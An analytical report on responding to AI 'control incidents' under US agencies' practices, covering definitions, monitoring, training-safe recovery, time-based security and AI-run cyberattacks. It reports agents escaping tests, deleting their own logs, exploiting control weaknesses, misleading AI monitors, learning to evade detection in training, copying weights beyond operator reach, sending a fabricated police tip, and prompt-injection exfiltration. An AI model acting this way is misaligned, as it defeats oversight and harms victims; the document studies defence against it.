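If the payroll system had refused the agent, the event could still have been a "near-miss", which the agencies define as an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The definition has no threshold for how serious an action must be to count as significant. The practices recommend severity scoring, but two companies could score the same episode differently, so their totals may not be comparable.

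"Implicit" covers a lot, because once an agent has done damage, almost anything it did can look like a breach of some unwritten limit. But without the word, an operator that had written few rules would have few incidents to report, however badly its agents behaved.

The definition does not mention harm. An agent that escapes its test environment and does nothing further has caused a control incident, but an agent that sends 50 patients to the wrong clinic while doing its assigned job has not.

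The definition doesn't settle cases where a model mistook a real company for a practice target. This happened in an OpenAI test when a target's made-up name matched a real domain, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a weakness that human error introduced, which suggests that an agent's action can count as one even if the test was badly configured. But an action is uninstructed only if the agent departed from its mandate, and it's doubtful that the agent did so here.

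### Target and source

The agencies contrast a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, with a cybersecurity incident as federal law defines it, in which a system or its information is the target. SP 800-61 uses that legal definition.

The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, since every intrusion has both a source and a target. The legal definition also covers violations of security policies, so many control incidents would also be cybersecurity incidents. The responder's position is different, however. Someone using the CSF normally owns the target and has no power over the source, while an operator dealing with a control incident owns the source and can usually stop it. Some control incidents lie outside cybersecurity altogether. The agencies mention agents that move physical equipment, contact outsiders or make payments without authorization.

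In May, Raunak and Cihon had instead separated incidents in which AI is "the object", because someone attacks it, from those in which it is "the subject", because its use or failure causes harm. The second category included both misuse of a model by criminals and malfunctions. In October the agencies left misuse out of their definition and kept only what an agent does without being instructed to.

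| Event | Category in May 2026 | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gang has its agent encrypt the hospital's records | Misuse | Yes | No, because the gang directed it |
| An attacker hides instructions in an email, and the hospital's agent sends out records | AI under attack | Yes | No, because the agencies treat the action as instructed |
| An AI company's agent strays from a test and alters the hospital's records | Malfunction | Yes | Yes, for the company |
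| The hospital's agent deletes its own log to finish sooner | Malfunction, if it causes harm | Probably, as a breach of policy | Yes |
| The hospital's agent does its job badly and patients miss appointments | Malfunction | Probably not | No |

In the third row, the hospital and the company have to respond to the same event as different kinds of incident. The hospital needs to restore its records, and the company needs to find out why its agent left the test.

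### From six functions to five stages

The agencies group the ten practices into five stages (Prepare, Detect, Respond, Recover and Report) and give CSF references throughout. The mapping below is looser than those references because it is based on the purpose of each practice.

| Stage | Practices | Purpose | CSF functions with similar outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Limit what the agent can reach, and get people ready to stop it | Protect (PR.AA-05, limited permissions), Identify (ID.IM-02, tests and exercises), Govern (GV.RM-02, acceptable risk) |
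| Detect | 3–4 | Notice when the agent exceeds its limits, and keep it from interfering with the monitoring | Detect (DE.CM-09, monitoring of software and hardware), Protect (PR.PS-04, logs) |
| Respond | 5–6 | Preserve evidence and shut down the activity | Respond (RS.AN-07, incident data; RS.MI-01, containment) |
| Recover | 7 | Check that the limits hold before the agent resumes | Recover (RC.RP-05, integrity of what is restored), Identify (ID.IM-03, lessons from operations) |
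| Report | 8–10 | Tell affected parties, the government and the public | Respond (RS.CO-02, notification), Recover (RC.CO-04, public updates), Govern (GV.OC-03, legal duties) |

Folding Govern, Identify and Protect into Prepare is a smaller change than it looks, because Nelson and colleagues had already treated those three functions as the preparation level of incident response. Still, Govern is the hub of the CSF, and it appears most clearly in the practices as a requirement that senior leaders be satisfied with the risk before a training run, evaluation or deployment starts or resumes. One risk assessment can cover several runs, which saves work but could leave leaders relying on an assessment made before the agent changed.

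Reporting benefits most from the regrouping. The CSF has four Subcategories on communicating about incidents and recovery, split between Respond and Recover, while three of the ten practices concern reporting. A separate reporting stage makes sense for an AI operator because it may know about damage that the victim hasn't noticed, whereas a hospital that reports a break-in is mostly describing its own losses. SC Media notes that two of the organizations Anthropic managed to contact had not detected its agents' activity until the company told them.

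The stage combines activities that NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), another set of workshop slides, separates. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments so that all can learn, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. Under the practices, an operator first meets its legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. It may then voluntarily tell NIST's AI center and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why.

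Fear of lawsuits could weaken voluntary reporting. National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal protections. A company that did so might hesitate to give its transcripts to a hospital that could sue it.

### What the stages add to ordinary security

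A security manager would recognize much of the content. Under the first practice, for example, operators limit an agent's permissions, run it on single-use machines and route any network access it needs through a monitored gateway. The Russian technology site iXBT concluded in *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026) that the practices contain no fundamentally new methods and combine existing ones into a checklist. This is true of most of them, which supports NIST's view that tailoring is enough.

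Even with the familiar measures, however, the agencies tell operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities" in the controls. An employer who limits a nurse's permissions doesn't normally assume that she will look for a way around them. Because they expect this of agents, the agencies want people and AI systems to attack the controls before an agent operates under them, but would allow AI attackers only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

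Monitoring covers the model, the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), the host machine and the network. Operators also place "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them. The monitor needs protection too, because it reads text that the agent writes. If the monitor is an AI model, that text could mislead it, so the agencies advise treating anything the agent produces as a possible attack on the monitor. The CSF has outcomes for monitoring software and keeping logs, but none for a program that might mislead its monitor.

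Containment also has to extend beyond the agent that misbehaved. An ordinary worm spreads from machine to machine, so disconnecting the infected ones can stop it, but two agents that run on the same model can fail in the same way without ever being in contact. The practices have operators shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones, and investigate whether those were involved or had failed in parallel. The nearest equivalent in ordinary security is a flaw that many computers share, which an organization would look for under Identify. Investigators are to check the facts with people and with models from outside the misbehaving model's family, presumably because a closely related model could share its faults.

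### Restarting an agent without teaching it to hide

Recover in the CSF means restoring what an incident damaged, while in the practices it means deciding whether to restart the agent that caused the incident. The operator rebuilds the agent's environment from verified versions, confirms that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and checks that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did. The operator also records the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

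A replay tests the controls against one known sequence of actions. An agent given the same task again may act differently, so passing the replay is necessary for a safe restart but not sufficient.

Training changes a model's behavior by rewarding some results and penalizing others, so if the incident happened during training, the operator's response can become part of what the model learns. The agencies therefore ask for "training-safe recovery", meaning recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behavior behind the incident nor make later misbehavior harder to detect.

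Reinforcement is the simpler danger. Suppose an agent gets full marks on a test by taking the answers from a system it had no permission to enter. If the company closes the security gap but still uses those marks in training, it rewards the break-in. Discarding the results of the affected runs would avoid this.

Concealment is harder to prevent. Suppose an agent breaks its limits in 100 of 10,000 training tasks, and the company penalizes the 80 violations that its monitor catches. If the penalties only stop the behavior they target, the agent still breaks its limits 20 times and the monitor catches none of them. If the agent instead replaces 30 of the 80 with methods the monitor misses, it breaks its limits 50 times and the monitor still catches none. The company would see the same perfect result in both cases. It could guard against this by keeping a second monitor whose findings never affect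 training, although it would then know about some misbehavior and not penalize it directly.

No Subcategory of the CSF deals with this. The closest are those on improvement (ID.IM), which assume that lessons from an incident make the organization safer. That assumption is sound when the organization does the learning. A hospital can keep its review of a break-in from the burglar, who could also learn from it, but a company that trains an agent on its monitor's findings gives them to the agent directly. Training-safe recovery is the best evidence that control incidents need some guidance of their own. However, it applies only to organizations that train models, and a hospital that rents an agent could only ask the supplier about it.

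### NIST's warning that response life cycles "may fracture"

NIST went further in November 2026 in Internal Report 8621, its account of the May workshop, which more than 400 people attended. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes the report's warning that traditional response life cycles, built for conventional software, "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI".

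Apart from speed, the reasons for this view mostly concern what responders can detect and isolate. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, workshop participants doubted that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts would catch a prompt injection, a change in a model's behavior or an unauthorized action by an agent. They pointed out that an agent may connect to many tools and services, so isolating one machine may not stop it. An AI system can also respond differently to similar conditions, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident.

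The remark about isolation contradicts the draft Cyber AI Profile's claim that the methods of containment stay the same. If the hospital's scheduling agent holds passwords for the email, laboratory and payroll systems, unplugging its server may not stop jobs it started elsewhere. The hospital would have to cancel the agent's permissions in each system, and the workshop called for more work on this kind of containment. The hospital's aim would still be RS.MI-01, that incidents are contained, so the workshop's evidence counts against NIST's claim about methods but not against the outcome.

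Some of the criticism, including the warning that life cycles may fracture, may also apply partly to a life cycle that NIST has already replaced. In the workshop abstracts that NIST (2026) published, Robert Saul of AWS describes SP 800-61 as a four-phase life cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. He argues that each phase needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent. NIST had replaced that cycle with the six functions a year earlier, but practitioners have been slow to drop it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework from March, still has the same four phases.

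NIST plans to revise SP 800-61 again and is considering two parts. Part A would continue the tailoring approach and cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. By adding Part B, NIST would accept that some incidents need separate treatment even if no one has attacked anything. It has set no deadline for either part.

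If an AI company's agent altered the hospital's records, the hospital might not know which part to open, because the cause would belong in Part B and the effect in Part A. NIST could reduce this difficulty by giving both parts the same first steps and having them differ only after the point where investigators know what happened.

### The Japanese framework

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) identifies a similar problem but proposes a different solution. Its framework, AI-IRS, is based on the premise that "incidents are inevitable" and emphasizes limiting the damage once they occur. The institute considers existing frameworks such as SP 800-61 inadequate for situations specific to AI, namely decisions whose reasons nobody can observe and abnormal behavior that nobody can control.

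It adds observability and controllability as criteria for evaluating an AI system. Suppose a hospital's agent has assigned the wrong urgency to some of the day's 200 patients. If staff can see which decisions it made and why, they can recheck only those patients. If they can also stop it from assigning urgency, its other work can continue. With neither ability, they would have to recheck all 200 patients and shut the whole system down. The institute specifically warns of such excessive suspensions, so its framework is as relevant to absorbing harm as to stopping it.

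The CSF's outcomes for monitoring and containment describe what an organization achieves, whereas observability and controllability are properties of the AI system that a buyer can ask about before signing a contract. Japan AISI's framework is also written for organizations that deploy and operate AI, whom the US practices cover least. But it is less concrete than those practices, and Japan AISI says it is not a list of best practices. Because its criteria don't depend on who directed the agent, a hospital could apply them before it knew whether there had been an attacker.

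### Prompt injection and the problem of intent

Under the US practices, the classification does depend on whether the agent acted on its own. For example, a hospital might find that its scheduling agent has emailed 300 patient records to an unknown address. This is a control incident if the agent decided by itself that the recipient needed the records, but not if an attacker hid the instruction in a message that the agent read. The log shows the same email in both cases, and staff may need days to find the hidden message or satisfy themselves that none exists.

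A TechRadar column by the Mitiga co-founder lists the exclusion of prompt injection among the practices' blind spots. The agencies have a reasonable answer, which is that an injection is already a cybersecurity incident and ordinary guidance covers it. In May, Raunak and Cihon had grouped prompt injection with attacks on AI. Staff would also take much the same first steps either way: stop the agent, cancel its credentials and save the logs.

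The cause starts to matter when the hospital decides what else to shut down. An injection puts every agent that might read the same message at risk, including agents built on other models, while an uninstructed action points to a risk in agents built on the same model, whatever they have read. Until the hospital knows the cause, it is safer to pause both groups, though this disrupts more of its work. The cause also determines whether the model needs changing and which agency would want to hear about the incident.

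Other classifications depend less on who gave the order. In TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, complains that organizations have no shared definition of an AI incident. His own examples include both prompt injection and agents doing things their designers never intended. Porter also predicts that at least 80 percent of unauthorized AI transactions will come from internal breaches of policy rather than malicious attacks. His figure includes oversharing of information and unacceptable use, for which a person may be responsible, so even if he is right, most of these transactions may not be control incidents.

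### Victims who run no agents

The column mainly criticizes the practices for addressing AI companies and leaving out the victims of their agents. None of the outside organizations it names was training or evaluating an agent when the incident reached it. The column adapts the advice for victims, who should keep their own logs where no agent can alter them, treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim rather than as evidence, and make sure that an AI company can find someone to notify. They should also report the event as an intrusion, because from their side it was one.

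He also objects that the layers to be monitored do not include identity (the accounts, tokens and permissions through which an agent acts on other systems). Under the practices, operators revoke credentials, but only those they control. The practices also refer to a separate report on protecting identity tokens, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. This partly answers his objection. The workshop's participants also wanted better control of the accounts that agents use. Identity may be the most useful layer for a victim to monitor, because its records show what an agent did on the victim's own systems and are available without the AI company's cooperation.

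The government can reply that it has other guidance for these organizations. NSA and partner agencies abroad have issued recommendations for organizations that use AI agents. According to National Law Review, these include more than 100 best practices and cover risks such as agents that impersonate others. In September, NSA (2026) published advice on basic security for possible targets, arguing that attackers who use AI take advantage of poor hygiene. NIST has also said that future phases of its work may address agentic AI. Under the eighth practice, AI companies would notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target.

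These replies cover hospitals that use agents or want to keep attackers out. They help less when an AI company calls a hospital to say that an agent has been in the hospital's records. The hospital can start with the CSF outcome for checking incident reports and deciding how urgent they are (RS.MA-02). But it also has to know what to ask for, such as the times of access and the agent's transcript, and how far to trust an account from the party that caused the damage. The eighth practice encourages operators to share timelines and transcripts with victims' responders. A short companion guide for the people receiving them would answer most of the criticism without a new framework.

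### When no operator can stop the agent

Nearly every practice is an instruction to an operator. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, covers cases in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results. If an AI company's agent had copied its model's weights to machines the company can't reach, some of the practices would still help.

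| Stage | While the operator can stop the agent | Once it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limits what the agent can reach | Too late for this agent, but may keep the next one from escaping |
| Detect | The operator watches the model, harness, host and network | The operator sees only its own systems, and others have to look for the agent on theirs |
| Respond | The operator shuts the agent down | The operator can pause similar agents, cancel credentials it issued and study its own copy of the weights |
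| Recover | The operator restarts the agent after verifying containment | The operator cannot verify containment, so it has no basis for restarting |
| Report | The operator warns those affected | The operator also gives other defenders much of what they will know about the agent |

Preserving the weights is useful for more than investigation, because the company can run its copy in isolation to learn what the escaped agent is likely to do. A hospital attacked by a gang has no comparable way to study the gang.

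The definition fits the agent's escape better than what the agent does afterwards. When the agent copied itself out, it broke limits that its operator had set. Weeks later, on a stranger's server, it may have no operator whose limits it could break. If criminals find the copy and start giving it orders, they become its operator and its actions are instructed again, though the hospital it attacks would notice no difference.

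Somani and colleagues argue for comprehensive emergency protocols in such cases. The practices could supply the early part of a protocol, up to the point where the company tells the government and the victims that it has lost control of the agent. After that, the owners of the machines where the agent is running have to act, and the practices are not written for them.

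## Whether detection and response can keep pace with an AI attacker

Detection and response limit the harm only if the organization finishes both before the attacker reaches its goal. If a hospital isolates its infected machines an hour after a gang has copied the patient records, it has contained the incident, which meets RS.MI-01, but the gang still has the records. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

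The CSF sets no deadlines for its outcomes. An organization can add its own to a Target Profile, for instance by requiring staff to contain an intrusion within an hour of the first alert. Whether an hour is short enough depends on the attacker's speed, which AI may have changed.

### Time-based security

The security writer Winn Schwartau proposed measuring defenses in units of time long before AI agents existed. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, offered formulas for people who run or sell security systems. The central one compares three quantities:

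- P, protection time, is how long the safeguards hold the attacker up.
- D, detection time, is how long the defender takes to notice the attack.
- R, response time, is how long the defender then takes to stop it.

The defense holds if P > D + R.

Schwartau illustrates this with a robbery at a jewelry store. The police take 20 seconds to analyze the alarm call and 20 seconds to call a patrol car, which arrives one to four minutes later. The robbers count on a response time of two minutes. If the alarm takes one second to go off, D + R is 121 seconds, and if the shop window offers no protection (P = 0), the robbers have all 121 seconds inside the store. With the same response time, a window that held for three minutes would keep them out until the police arrived.

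When protection time (P) is shorter than detection time (D) plus reaction time (R), the attacker has D + R − P in which to do damage. Schwartau calls this exposure time and treats it as the measure of the greatest risk to a network. He wanted defenders to concentrate on faster detection and reaction because he considered protection unmeasurable. An organization can now partly measure protection by timing an AI agent's attack on a copy of its network, but the result holds only for that agent.

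### A person and an agent against the same hospital

Suppose a hospital takes 4 hours to notice an intruder and 2 more hours to stop them, so detection and response (D + R) take 6 hours. A skilled person would need 20 hours to reach the patient records, and an agent that works ten times as fast would need 2. These values are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| What the hospital changes | Against the person | Against the agent |
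|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stops the attack with 14 hours to spare | Is 4 hours too late |
| Detects an hour sooner | 15 hours to spare | 3 hours too late |
| Responds an hour sooner | 15 hours to spare | 3 hours too late |
| Adds a safeguard that takes a person an hour's work to get past | 15 hours to spare | 3 hours 54 minutes too late |
| Adds a fixed one-hour wait, such as a delay before new administrator accounts work | 15 hours to spare | 3 hours too late |

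None of the changes matters against the person, because the hospital would have stopped the person anyway. Against the agent, an hour saved under Detect helps exactly as much as an hour saved under Respond. Many safeguards under Protect add work for the attacker, but work that would take the person an hour delays the agent by only six minutes, because the agent does it ten times as fast. Safeguards keep their full value if they impose a fixed wait or if no amount of work will get past them.

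Speeding up only detection or only response would not be enough to protect this hospital's records. Even an instant response would come 2 hours too late, and if the hospital detected the agent instantly, its 2-hour response would finish just as the agent reached the records.

Exposure time is also a poor measure of harm unless we know what the attacker does with it. If the hospital cuts exposure from four hours to three, an agent that copies 1,000 records an hour gets 3,000 instead of 4,000. An agent that encrypts everything within minutes of reaching its goal does the same damage in either case, so against ransomware the hospital gains little from shortening exposure until D + R falls below P.

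### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is one of the few detailed accounts of a real attack run largely by AI. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

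People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The company bases this on the pattern of activity and its pace, which reached several operations a second, but doesn't show how it calculated the share. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that outside critics were skeptical of the estimate.

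The timings are more useful to a defender than the share. In one of Anthropic's examples, the AI spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and getting in, and the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the plan. In another, the AI spent 2 to 6 hours getting data out of a database and sorting it by intelligence value, with 5 to 20 minutes of human review. Together, the two steps took between about 3 and 10.5 hours. The hospital with a D + R of 6 hours would have responded too late to stop the fastest version of this attack, but in time to stop the slowest. An actual intrusion would also have included collecting passwords and moving between machines, for which Anthropic gives no times.

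Human reviews took only 3 to 5 percent of the time in these examples, so removing them would barely have made the attack faster. It would have let the group run more attacks at once, because approvals need a person's attention. Claude's unreliability may have slowed the group more than the reviews did. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks in November 2025, but the models have improved a good deal since then.

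Anthropic discovered the campaign by monitoring use of its own model. It then spent ten days working out the campaign's extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organizations. The report doesn't say whether any victims had already noticed the attack.

### Simulated attacks by the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far AI models can get in attacks on simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

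In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system simulation that no model had completed before.

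| Reported | Simulation | Model | Complete solutions | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | Automated protection on the machines, nobody responding |
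| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | The same |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | The same |

Each model had only ten attempts, so luck could explain much of the difference between three successes and six. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's first report on it, one fewer than in the May results. The trend over the year is too large for luck to explain.

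The 20-hour estimate measures how long the attack would take a person. It is not a value for P, because a model might take more or less time. The models also started with access to the network, nobody was looking for them, and they faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* said that the ranges still had no active defenders.

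Zero Energy comes closer to measuring P. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional research company, with separate administrative workstations, encrypted or signed internal traffic, protective software on each machine, and no route that the designers deliberately left open. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to gain control of the research systems, at a cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

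If the hospital had a network this strong, its 6 hours for detection and response would end more than 9 hours before GPT-6.2 Astra's median run finished, but 42 minutes after its fastest run did. A defender who plans around the median should expect to respond too late sometimes, and at $50 to $168 a run, an attacker can afford to keep trying.

Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards and one of Windows' password protections were off, and the systems lacked the latest patches. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. AISI also noted that a real attacker would first have to get into the network and then avoid or outpace anyone watching it.

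On the other hand, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many companies' networks. He also said the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Both remarks seem right. The first concerns P, which the models have shortened, and the second concerns D and R, which the test did not measure.

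Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, provides a little evidence on D. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored the model at 52 percent on evading detection, against 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra was a much stronger attacker overall. If that pattern holds, each new model will reach its goal sooner without being much harder to detect. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which may mean that its targets were harder than AISI's. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders, but acknowledges that they are much more complex and expensive. No public test has yet timed an AI attacker against a competent security team.

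### Figures from real attacks in 2026

Reports of real attacks in late 2026 often involve agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let an AI model operate hacking tools and decide what to try next. A developer released one of them, ARTEX, as free software for authorized security testing in July 2026, and criminals were using it by August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* describes an FBI notice of 13 November, which said that some intrusions took under three hours from the choice of target to privileged access.

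| Who gives the figure | Figure | What it measures | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Under 3 hours | Choosing a target to privileged access, with ARTEX | "Some" intrusions, with no average |
| Elastic, a security vendor | 8 minutes on average | First infection to use of stolen credentials | One step of an attack, with no separate figure for AI |
| Anthropic | 1 to 4 hours | Finding and exploiting a weakness, in GTG-1002 | An example from one campaign |
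| AISI | 15.4 hours (median) | Taking over a hardened simulated network | No human or AI defenders |

The Elastic figure comes from one of the company's vice presidents, whom MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes arguing that defenders need automation, which Elastic sells. The figure may well be accurate, but using a stolen password is usually an early step in an attack, so the figure doesn't mean that defenders have eight minutes to save their data.

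The range from minutes to most of a day suggests that the state of the network matters at least as much as the attacker's speed. Good protection can still make an attack take much longer. This may explain why so much of the NCSC's and CISA's advice covers ordinary precautions, such as removing unnecessary internet connections and installing urgent patches quickly, which the draft Cyber AI Profile also ranks highly.

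Agents are also easy to notice, at least for now. The FBI says ARTEX produces noisy traffic, which may set off alerts but leaves defenders little time to act on them. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that Ireland's cybersecurity agency expects fast agents to blunder into honeypots and other decoys. An attacker could tell its agent to go slowly and imitate a person, but would then lose much of the advantage of using one. If the agent in the hospital example slowed down tenfold, it would need 20 hours again. The hospital would then win unless the disguise raised its detection time from 4 hours to 18 or more.

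If detection is fairly quick, most of the delay is in the response. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says in the same Help Net Security article that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. This is his judgment, not a measurement, but it fits the figures above. A defender who received an alert after one minute and took an hour to decide would usually be in time for a three-hour attack but much too late for a ten-minute one.

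According to CISA's alert of 30 November, these frameworks use the same techniques against the same vulnerabilities as before, but with greater speed and scale. Scale lengthens R because an intrusion may have to wait while responders handle others. Suppose the hospital has one team, which handles one intrusion at a time and needs 2 hours to contain each. If an agent breaks in by three separate routes at once, the team contains the third intrusion after 6 hours. Shortening each response by half an hour would reduce that to 4.5 hours, so time saved in Respond is worth more when attacks come together.

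### Incidents that went unnoticed for weeks

In the 2026 incidents in which AI companies' agents strayed from training or tests, the delays lasted weeks or months. A TechRadar column by Mitiga's co-founder gives three of these delays, though they measure different things. Many organizations delete their logs after 90 days, so the evidence can disappear before the victim hears about the incident, according to the column.

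| Incident | Delay, according to the column | What the delay covers | Time left before a 90-day log runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic model sends a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July | 72 days | Detection | 18 days |
| An OpenAI agent's breach in Australia | 84 days | From the breach to notifying Australia | 6 days |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies in May | About four months | From the breach to Google's confirmation | None, for about a month |

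The column attributes only the first figure to a statement by the company concerned, and its author sells security services, so it doesn't establish any of the three on its own. Even if the figures are roughly right, they don't show that AI companies take months to detect their agents' actions. OpenAI could have discovered the breach the next day and spent the rest of the 83 days investigating and consulting lawyers, or discovered it on day 83 and called Australia at once. Better monitoring would help only in the second case.

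If a victim doesn't notice an attack itself, its detection time is the time the AI company takes to detect the attack plus the time the company takes to notify the victim. Two of the organizations that Anthropic contacted after its incidents had been in this position. A victim with good logs and someone reading them would not have to wait for the company to notify it.

The false tip is an especially hard case for time-based security because an agent that can send messages needs almost no time to send a harmful one. P is then close to zero, as with the unprotected shop window, and exposure lasts from the first message until someone corrects it. Better detection could not realistically have stopped the tip from arriving, though catching it on the first day could have limited how people acted on it. The company could have prevented the tip by not letting the agent contact outsiders, which is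 an outcome under Protect.

Detection is also harder in these incidents than in an ordinary intrusion because the agents' assigned work can look like an attack. When a company tests a model's hacking skills, it expects to see hacking in the logs, so an alarm is useful only if it can detect that the target is wrong. AISI had the same difficulty when it ran seven models through 122 simulated attacks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, in 10 of the runs, which took place over four days in July 2026. The other 112 runs presumably contained many attacks that AISI had asked for.

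### Whether AI shortens detection and response too

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, which is the premise of the Defend focus area in NIST's draft Profile. If AI cut the hospital's D and R tenfold along with P, the ratio of D + R to P would not change. D + R would fall from 6 hours to 36 minutes, and the hospital would stop the 2-hour attack with more than an hour to spare.

Defenders have plausible reasons to expect AI to improve detection and response somewhat. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which announces joint work with the NCSC, lists three uses for defenders: strengthening systems, improving detection and investigation, and automating the response. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the data from GTG-1002. Elastic says that two-thirds of security operations centers, the teams that monitor an organization's systems, spend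 a full day each week combining data from tools that don't work together. A model could probably do much of that work.

None of these sources gives detection or response times from before and after defenders adopted AI, so the size of the improvement is guesswork. AISI can say how many hours and dollars GPT-6.2 Astra needs to take over a network, but the case for AI in defense relies on lists of uses and on what vendors hope their products will do.

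The evidence is better for strengthening systems beforehand. During a two-week exercise, AISI had frontier models search a test version of its own cloud platform for faulty settings, and its staff found and fixed several problems. The result is modest and comes from one organization, but the problems were real and nobody had to respond in a hurry. In Schwartau's terms, strengthening systems this way lengthens P. Defenders can also start before the attacker and take as long as they like, which they can't do during an attack.

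AI companies can also help detect attacks, as Anthropic did, but only while attackers use models that run on the companies' own services. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where no AI company can monitor its use. In July 2026, AISI found that such models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on its cyber tests. Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. If attackers switch to them, victims will have to detect attacks entirely on their own, and no AI company will be able to ban the attacker's account.

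### The cost of responding automatically

The quickest way to shorten R is to let software isolate a suspicious machine without human approval. But Roth sensibly spends part of the hour considering whether stopping the system would do more harm than the attack. Software that skips this step will sometimes shut down a laboratory because a technician ran an unusual program.

Suppose automatic isolation would stop each real attack on the hospital an hour sooner, saving 6 service-hours (hours of normal service for the whole hospital). With two real attacks a year, it would save 12 service-hours. Suppose it also isolates a healthy machine by mistake 300 times a year, and the hospital loses a tenth of a service-hour each time while someone checks the machine and reconnects it. The hospital would lose 30 service-hours a year to these mistakes, 18 more than it saves, even though the system works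 as intended in every real attack.

These numbers are also assumptions, but the imbalance behind them is common. Real attacks are rare compared with the harmless events that resemble them, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. The hospital could do better by letting the software isolate only office computers. If each mistake there loses a hundredth of a service-hour, 300 mistakes lose 3 service-hours. Even if the narrower rule kept only half the benefit, it would save 6 service-hours, more than the mistakes lose. A person would still decide whether to isolate laboratory machines and ventilators.

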